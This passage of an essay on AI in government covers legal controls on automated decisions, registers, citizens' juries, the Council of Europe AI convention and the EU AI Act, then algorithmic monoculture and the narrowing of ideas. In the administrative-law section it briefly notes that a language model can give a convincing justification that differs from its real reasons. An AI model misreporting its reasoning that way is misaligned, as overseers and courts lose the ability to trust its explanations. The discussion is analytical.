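The available legal measures strengthen explicit control, but none would restore the leverage people have as workers and taxpayers. The most basic measure is to require a law before the state automates a decision. Since 2017, German federal law has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision leaves no room for discretion.

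The content of the authorising law matters more than its existence. Australia's social security legislation already let a computer program make any decision the head of the department could make. But this general permission did not mention income averaging, and Robodebt was still unlawful.

The German state of Hesse is a more encouraging example. In 2018 it authorised its police to link and analyse databases automatically, which they did with software from the American company Palantir. In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled the law unconstitutional because it set hardly any limits on the data and methods the police could use. The court held that the legislature had to set the essential limits itself. Hesse rewrote its law that year, and the police kept the software under tighter rules. The court also struck down a similar law in Hamburg before the police there had used it.

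The ruling forced elected politicians to debate what the software could do, a debate that never took place over the housing model. It did not guarantee that they would choose well. A legislature can pass a detailed but bad law, and a governing majority may be reluctant to restrict its own ministries.

### Registers, expiry dates and citizens' juries

Voters and legislators cannot control systems they do not know about. Green's proposal would require public approval of each system. A lighter measure is a public register that lists the algorithms in use and explains what they do. The United Kingdom made its register mandatory for central government departments in February 2024, but by January 2025 it contained only 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee.

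The public learned about a more troubling system through a freedom of information request. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, used the request to obtain the welfare department's analysis of a model that flagged possible fraud in claims for advance payments. As the Guardian reported in December 2024, the analysis found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag people in some groups, depending on characteristics such as age, disability and nationality. A register would be more useful if an agency could not lawfully spend money on a system until it had published an entry. Even from a complete register, people only learn that a system exists, so someone still has to read the entry and have a way to act on it.

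Expiry dates make legislators reconsider a system even if nobody complains. In May 2023 France authorised a trial of software that scans security camera footage for events such as crowd surges and abandoned luggage. The law was meant for the Paris Olympics, excluded facial recognition and expired on 31 March 2025. An official evaluation committee found that the software was reasonably good at detecting people in forbidden areas but often wrong about abandoned objects.

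Parliament voted to extend the trial to 2027 anyway. The Constitutional Council struck out the extension in April 2025 because it had too little to do with the rest of the bill. The government then put a similar extension into its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. The expiry date led to an evaluation and a second debate, but legislators may still renew a system despite poor results, so a law could state in advance how well the system must perform to qualify for renewal. An expiry date also has little force if the agency can no longer do the work without the software, so the legislature should require the agency to keep a working alternative.

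A citizens' assembly brings together randomly chosen members of the public, who hear from experts, discuss a question for several days and make recommendations. A citizens' jury is a smaller version. Britain's data protection regulator helped to set up two juries in 2019, with 36 people in all, to consider whether it matters more that an AI system is as accurate as possible or that its decisions can be explained. The jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, but thought explanations were at least as important in recruitment and criminal justice.

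The result counts against a strict reading of Danaher's first premise. After several days of discussion, ordinary people were willing to give up some understanding of how a public service allocates kidneys, but not of how it treats offenders. The regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, a research body, drew on the juries for guidance they published in 2020. The guidance is not binding, which is the usual weakness of such juries. Thirty-six people also have no mandate from anyone else, so they should not make the law. A reasonable compromise is to require the government to respond publicly to an assembly's recommendations before a legislature votes.

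### Limits borrowed from administrative law

Legislatures have long delegated decisions to agencies that know more than they do and may pursue their own aims. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) suggests that the rules American law developed for those agencies could also limit what people hand over to AI. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be explicit when it delegates major questions. An agency must give its true reasons, not a justification it thought of afterwards. It must also announce proposed rules, invite comments and consider them.

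For the housing model, the first rule would require the council rather than the contractor to define need. Under the rule about major questions, councillors would still have to decide whether to move flats from families to single people, even if the model recommended it. Caputo also suggests people might have to set critical risk thresholds themselves, or at least instruct and oversee any AI that helps set them.

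The requirement to give true reasons is harder to transfer to automated systems. A language model can write a convincing justification for almost any decision, including one it reached for other reasons. Caputo hopes that techniques for examining a model's internal workings will eventually provide better assurance that its stated reasons are true than anyone can get about a human official's. Until they do, a court should give little weight to the reasons a system gives for its own decisions.

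A case from Arkansas shows that the duty to consult the public can work. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received, a decision nurses had previously made using their own judgement. Many people lost hours, and several sued. A state court blocked the algorithm in 2018 because the agency's public notice had not properly disclosed the change. The plaintiffs did not have to prove that the algorithm was inaccurate or biased. The agency introduced a different algorithm in 2019, so the ruling did not restore the nurses' discretion.

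### The Council of Europe convention and the AI Act's entry on elections

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, has written the first binding international treaty on AI. Article 5 of this Framework Convention requires each party to take measures that seek to stop anyone using AI to undermine democratic institutions and processes, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges. Parties must also seek to protect people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. Article 7 requires measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy, and Article 19 calls for public discussion of important questions about AI.

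These articles cover a wider range of threats than any other law discussed here, but they leave almost every choice to the states. A government could claim to comply with Article 7 by pointing to its existing data protection law. The convention also exempts activities that protect national security and lets each state decide how to deal with private companies that are not acting for a public authority.

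The treaty opened for signature in September 2024. The European Parliament approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Albania became the 21st signatory a month later, according to another Council of Europe notice (2026). Signing does not bind a state, and the convention takes effect only about three months after five parties have ratified it. At least three of the five must be Council of Europe members, and the EU is not one. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, which already lists Albania's signature, gives no date of entry into force for the EU, and the convention does not appear to have taken effect since.

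The EU AI Act has binding duties and an enforcement system, but covers democracy much more narrowly. Annex III lists as high-risk those systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software that plans a candidate's travel. A chatbot built to win votes for a party is high-risk, but a feed that shifts votes by promoting angry posts probably isn't, because its provider intends only to keep people scrolling.

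General chatbots fall between the two. Before the October 2025 election, the Dutch data protection authority asked four of them how invented voters with a range of views should vote. The chatbots put one of the same two parties first more than half the time, whatever the voter's views. The authority warned people not to rely on chatbots for voting advice, and it considers systems that give such advice high-risk. Providers could argue, however, that they never intended to influence anyone's vote.

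The entry also covers only how people choose a government, not what the government automates. A system that helps a ministry draft laws or set its budget is not on the list. The housing model would probably count as high-risk because it allocates public assistance, but its provider could meet every duty in Chapter III without anyone asking whether the council had decided to define need as cost to the health service.

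## Epistemic diversity

A new council can replace a bad housing policy only if someone has thought of a better one. Voters, journalists and officials get their ideas from what they read, whom they talk to and, increasingly, from AI assistants. If all of these sources favor the same ideas, people may overlook the same alternatives even if they keep every right described so far.

Epistemic diversity is the variety of sources, methods and viewpoints behind a society's beliefs. It differs from media pluralism, which concerns who owns and runs the media. A country with fifty independent newspapers has media pluralism, but if all fifty reprint one agency report about a flood, their readers get a single account. Epistemic diversity also differs from demographic diversity, which concerns who people are. A committee with members from ten countries may still know only what one chatbot told them all.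 Disagreement does not guarantee epistemic diversity either, since two parties can argue for years over a crime figure that both took from the same faulty survey.

People can also agree and still have epistemic diversity. If three laboratories date a rock by different methods and get the same answer, their agreement is stronger evidence than getting the same answer three times with one method, because different methods are unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

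### Measuring variety in texts and decisions

The quickest way to compare texts is to have software turn each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers then calculate the cosine similarity of two lists, which is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. Shared topic, length and style also raise the score, so a high score does not prove that two texts express the same idea.

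A slower method counts claims. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, split AI answers into separate claims, group the claims that mean the same thing and calculate

*D* = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*),

where *pᵢ* is the share of all claims that fall into group *i*. If an assistant makes four different claims equally often, *D* is 4. If one of the four accounts for 85 percent of its output and the others for 5 percent each, *D* is only about 1.8.

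The usual test of whether decisions are linked compares the share of people rejected by every decision-maker with the share expected if the decisions were independent. When two employers each reject 40 percent of applicants, independent decisions would leave 16 percent rejected by both. If both rejected the same 30 percent, their decisions would be strongly linked, but not necessarily wrong, because some applicants may suit neither job.

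### Ten employers and one model

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers use the same or very similar algorithms. Suppose a good candidate applies to ten employers, each with a 0.2 probability of wrongly rejecting her. If their errors are independent, all ten reject her with probability 0.2¹⁰, or about once in ten million cases. If they share one model that always gives the same answer, all ten reject her in one case in five.

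If ten employers each wrongly reject 20 percent of good candidates, a good candidate who applies to all ten will be wrongly rejected twice on average, whether the employers' errors are independent or shared. An audit of any single employer would find the same error rate in both cases. But if the errors are independent, most good candidates lose only a couple of chances, whereas if they are shared, all ten employers reject the same fifth of good candidates.

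Most real systems fall somewhere in between. Suppose one good candidate in ten has something in her record that every model misreads, such as a long gap for illness. Call this share *s*, and let *r* be the rate at which each model independently rejects the other good candidates. The probability that all *n* models reject a good candidate is then

*s* + (1 − *s*)*rⁿ*.

With *s* = 0.1 and an overall error rate still at 20 percent, *r* is about 0.11, and ten models all reject a good candidate about 10 percent of the time. Replacing one supplier with ten would halve the number of good candidates rejected everywhere, but adding more suppliers would barely lower that number further, because it would not reduce *s*.

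Hedden and Raghavan (2026) object in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the ten employers in this kind of example still have ten jobs to fill. If they all rank candidates identically, the second employer hires the runner-up, and so on, so the number of people left without a job is the same as with ten separate models. This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture causes unemployment. It works less well for loans or insurance, where a company that rejects one applicant does not have to accept another. It also doesn't address who is left without a job. A shared model can reject the same person for as long as employers use it, while someone who is unlucky with separate models this year may well be lucky next year.

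### When a more accurate model makes hiring worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared model can do harm overall even when it is more accurate than the recruiters it replaces.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm available to both. The recruiters make independent errors, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest remaining candidate on its chosen ranking, and candidates always accept.

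The theorem needs two further assumptions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either ranking must be better on average than the second candidate on that ranking. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, for any level of recruiter accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will rationally choose, although they would hire better people on average if neither used it.

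A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Rankings follow the Mallows model, one of those that Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for a recruiter and by 0.46 for the algorithm. A recruiter then puts the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm 60 percent. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

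| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its recruiter** | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each gets 1.236, compared with 1.241 if both keep their recruiters, because a second recruiter sometimes spots the person the first one missed. The best candidate goes unhired in 11.6 percent of cases with two recruiters and 12.7 percent with the shared algorithm.

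The loss in this example is less than half a percent. Kleinberg and Raghavan give another example, with a different pattern of errors, in which the loss is about 4 percent. In some standard models of ranking, sharing the algorithm makes no difference, and in others it can help. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the recruiters, both firms should use it.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, extended the model to any number of firms and sources of advice. They proved that firms acting in their own interest achieve at least half of the best possible total value, provided no hire has negative value and each source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. They call this close to optimal, although it allows a loss of up to 50 percent. Without the second condition, for example if the sources are systematically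 biased, there may be no limit on the loss.

The problem comes from lost information, so a shared model that keeps the information avoids it. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates. Firms did best when they all used the average of everyone's separate estimates, slightly worse when each used its own estimate, and worst when they shared a single ordinary estimate. But the average requires firms to keep producing separate estimates, and each firm can save money by leaving that to the others.

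They consider a failure to explore perhaps the strongest objection to monoculture. If every firm's model rejects self-taught programmers, no firm hires one, and there is no data to show whether the model was wrong. A designer can fix this by raising the scores of candidates whose predictions are uncertain, but an employer has little reason to pay for experiments whose results help its competitors.

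### What hiring data show

The best real-world evidence comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used one vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model trained on the results of an employer's current staff either recommended them or did not.

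Of the people who applied for four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation. If decisions were independent, the average rejection rate of 42 percent would imply roughly 3 percent. Only 522 people applied for ten positions, and 4 percent of them, about 20 people, got no recommendation. For comparison, the researchers examined an earlier study that had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies with no single screening system in common. In that study, the number of applicants rejected everywhere matched what independent decisions would produce.

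The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, so this does not prove that the models were wrong about anyone. Part of the link between decisions may also come from shared data, since pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days. But when pymetrics ran a sample of applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant got at least 52 recommendations, so none was unsuitable for every job even by the company's own standards.

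Language models from different companies can reject the same job applicants. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten models from ten providers by having them choose between pairs of invented applicants in 76 occupations. Each model was tested before and after post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as they want. The share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6 percent to 17.3 percent after post-training.

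Some of that agreement is welcome, because post-training also made the models better at matching qualifications to jobs. But post-training made eight of the ten models less likely to choose older applicants, and exclusion rates afterward ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 percent across demographic groups. All ten were fairly small open models, so the figures may not hold for the largest commercial ones.

### Whether AI makes writing more alike

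Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024) made this question prominent. In their experiment, 293 people wrote very short stories, some of them with one or up to five ideas from GPT-4, and 600 others rated the results. Readers found the stories written with AI ideas more creative, especially those by less creative writers, but these stories were more alike than those written without AI ideas.

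Later studies have mostly had similar results. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants and found that AI assistance considerably reduced the diversity of people's ideas (*g* = −0.86). The kind of model matters, however. In an experiment by Padmakumar and He, cited in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), essays written with a post-trained model were less varied in meaning than those written with a base model. Style may also narrow more than substance. Sourati and colleagues analyzed 880,000 texts and found that language models made writing simpler and more uniform but left the core content the same, according to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026).

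Other experiments found no narrowing, or the reverse. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), people who saw many AI ideas before offering their own produced a more varied collection than people who saw none. About 65 percent of the time, a random pair of ideas from the first group differed more than a random pair from the second. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports no narrowing when the suggestions came from deliberately varied AI personas, although the study was too small to settle the matter. These results suggest that the narrowing comes largely from giving everyone similar suggestions, which designers can change.

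In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the answers appeared to form two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

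Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed these results and found them much weaker than they look. Jiang and colleagues had compared their scores with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.1. But answers to the same request that express plainly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, have a similarity of about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 percent of such pairs exceed 0.8. Pairs of the original answers do so two to three times as often, which still indicates some convergence, but less than the first comparison suggested. The revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* accepts that its comparison is only a reference point.

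The metaphors for time formed one large group and many small ones. Rivers appeared in 90 percent of the original models' answers and weaving in 3 percent. Even the high share of rivers is hard to interpret without knowing what people would write, since poets and philosophers have compared time to a river for more than two thousand years. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for three of the requests, but discarded them because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

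They also found that asking a model to write as a poet who avoids clichés made its answers considerably more varied by several measures. Among the answers they could classify, the share built on the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 percent, but the number of different ideas did not clearly rise. *IDEAFix* (2026) similarly found that better prompts made individual ideas more original, but models from different companies still drew on much the same range of ideas.

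### Knowledge collapse

Andrew Peterson uses the term "knowledge collapse" for a process in which people increasingly get information from AI that covers only part of what humanity knows, until the rest drops out of use. This process could reinforce itself. If AI assistants rarely mention a local farming method, fewer people write about it, and later models have even less to learn from. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on other models' output lose the rarest material first.

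Wright and colleagues tested whether the first stage is happening. They collected 70 million claims by asking 27 models about 155 topics in 200 ways, then compared these claims with those on the first 40 pages of Google results for each topic. Diversity generally rose between models released in late 2022 and those released in 2025, whereas a steady collapse would have lowered it. But the web pages were still at least 19 percent more diverse than the most diverse model, GPT-5.

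Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones from the same period. Letting a model consult web pages while it answered greatly increased the variety of its claims, but the gain was largest for topics about the United States and a few other large countries. For five of eight countries, the models' answers on local topics reflected English Wikipedia significantly more than Wikipedia in the local language. Someone who asks in English about a figure from another country's history is therefore likely to get an account that reflects how outsiders see that figure.

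The comparison slightly favors search, because hardly anyone reads 40 pages. But nobody asks an assistant the same thing in 200 ways either, and a person who reads three websites can at least see that there are three authors. The study also counts both true and false claims. It is good evidence that assistants omit a lot, but it does not show that people who use them know less.

### Feeds under the Digital Services Act

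The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest online platforms and search engines since 2023. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender system that is not based on profiling, such as a chronological feed. Article 27 also requires platforms to explain the main criteria their recommender systems use.

The Act does not require platforms to publish how many people choose the alternative, and no reliable total seems to be public. The number is probably low, because most people keep default settings and platforms have little incentive to advertise an option that reduces the time people spend on them. In October 2025, after a complaint by the campaign group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court found that Meta had made its alternative too hard to find and had switched users back to the profiled feed. The court ordered Meta to respect users' choices, and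 Meta said it would appeal.

Chronological feeds might do little for epistemic diversity even if everyone used them. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) moved thousands of consenting Americans to chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram for three months around the 2020 election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw more from politically mixed sources, but on both platforms they also saw more from untrustworthy ones. Their political attitudes did not measurably change.

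A feed without profiling can make a society's reading more uniform. Suppose a profiled feed shows each of a thousand people 20 articles on subjects they already like. Each person's reading is narrow, but together they may read thousands of different articles. If a feed based on popularity replaces it, they all read the same 20. Article 38 gives people some control over how a platform uses information about them, which is valuable in itself, but it does not reliably increase variety.

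The Act's duties on systemic risk are broader. Under Articles 34 and 35, the largest services must assess at least once a year how their design affects matters such as fundamental rights, media pluralism, elections and public debate, and must take reasonable steps to reduce the risks they find. A platform could therefore have to examine whether its ranking was driving local news out of circulation. Independent auditors check compliance, and approved researchers can request data.

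This comes closer than any other rule in force to treating diversity as a property of a whole society, but it has two weaknesses. Each company assesses only its own service, so five platforms could each contribute a little to the same narrowing and each reasonably call its share minor. The Act also does not define how much variety is enough, so the companies decide first. Gürtler and colleagues argue that the problem lies more in the structure of the whole information environment than in individual false posts. If they are right, regulators would have to compare services with one another instead of reading their reports separately.

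### Several suppliers, open models and several answers

A government worried about monoculture could require its agencies to buy from different suppliers. This protects them if one supplier fails or raises its prices, but it offers less protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random and used it to shortlist the top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants made no shortlist, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms' preferences had been independent. Some of those applicants may have been weak, but the gap is too large to assume that models from different suppliers will judge applicants differently. A buyer should run the candidate systems on the same past cases and check whether they make errors about the same people.

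Open models, which anyone can download and modify, make variety possible but don't guarantee it. The ten models in Bone and colleagues' experiment were all open and still tended to agree. Openness lets people retrain a model on local records or in a smaller language, or start from a version without the post-training that seems to produce much of the agreement. A regional library service might do this well, but a small employer would probably download the most popular model and use it unchanged, as its competitors do.

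Designs that show several answers have more direct support. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, 132 of the 750 answers to a request for a metaphor about time gave several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 different comparisons appeared only in those answers. But showing several options widens the range of what people think only if they don't all choose the first one. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) notes that several assistants with different roles may expose writers to more possibilities but may also distract them.

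The point at which people consult AI may matter more than the number of answers they collect. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) recommends that people develop ideas first, in their own language, and then use AI to refine them. It draws on research in which groups solved problems better when their members were only partly connected, which kept one early suggestion from dominating. A ministry could apply this cheaply by asking three teams to draft options before they consult an AI assistant or each other.

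### Why the AI Act misses these effects

The AI Act applies its high-risk duties, and the intended-purpose test that triggers them, to one system at a time. Suppose ten employers use ten different CV rankers, each of which wrongly rejects 20 percent of good candidates, and this error rate counts as acceptable. Every provider can document its data, test for bias and sign its declaration, but nobody has to check whether the ten systems reject the same people. If the ten employers use one ranker, its provider knows this, but the Act doesn't clearly require it to consider what happens to someone whom all ten reject.

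Bias testing might miss the problem, because the people every system rejects may share no characteristic that discrimination law protects. Greater accuracy may not solve it either. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that improvements to individual models mostly left the pattern in place. The Act's separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models address "systemic risk", but each provider again assesses its own model.

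The EU database of high-risk systems could help a little. Public authorities must register their use of most Annex III systems, so an outsider could count how many welfare agencies depend on one product. Private employers don't have to register their use. A modest change would require providers to report how many deployers use a system for the same kind of decision, and let a regulator run the most widely used systems on a common set of test cases. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that agencies monitor monoculture and use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' data, because no single employer can see what happened to an applicant elsewhere.

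### Uniformity, false beliefs and official ideas of diversity

Some decisions should be uniform. Two families with the same income should receive the same benefit whichever office they apply to. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single algorithm can make discrimination easier to find and remove, because there is only one ranking to inspect. The case for using several decision systems is therefore weak when the law already fixes the right answer, and an independent check of the shared rule is better protection. The case for several systems is much stronger when nobody knows the right answer in advance, as in choosing whom to hire or which research to fund.

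A second objection is that many views are wrong. An assistant that gave equal space to the claim that vaccines cause autism would present a more diverse set of claims but leave its users worse informed. Maximising diversity is therefore a poor goal. A society needs enough independent inquiry to discover when a popular belief is mistaken, and the freedom to agree once there is enough evidence. Doctors now agree that smoking causes cancer, and medicine is no worse for it. It would have done great harm if a single source had settled the question for all doctors in 1930, before the major studies were done.

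The most serious danger is that a government with the power to require diversity would also decide which views count towards it. From 1949 to 1987, American broadcasters had to present contrasting views on controversial public issues. The journalist Fred Friendly later documented how people working for the Democratic Party in the 1960s organised complaints under this rule to pressure right-wing radio stations. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", which leaves officials to judge what neutral means.

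That is a good reason to prefer rules that don't require officials to rate opinions. Without deciding who is right about immigration, a regulator can count how many employers depend on the same model, publish how often different systems reject the same applicants, and give researchers access to platforms' data. A duty to make chatbots "balanced" would require the regulator to decide who is right, and the next government could use the same power to decide differently.
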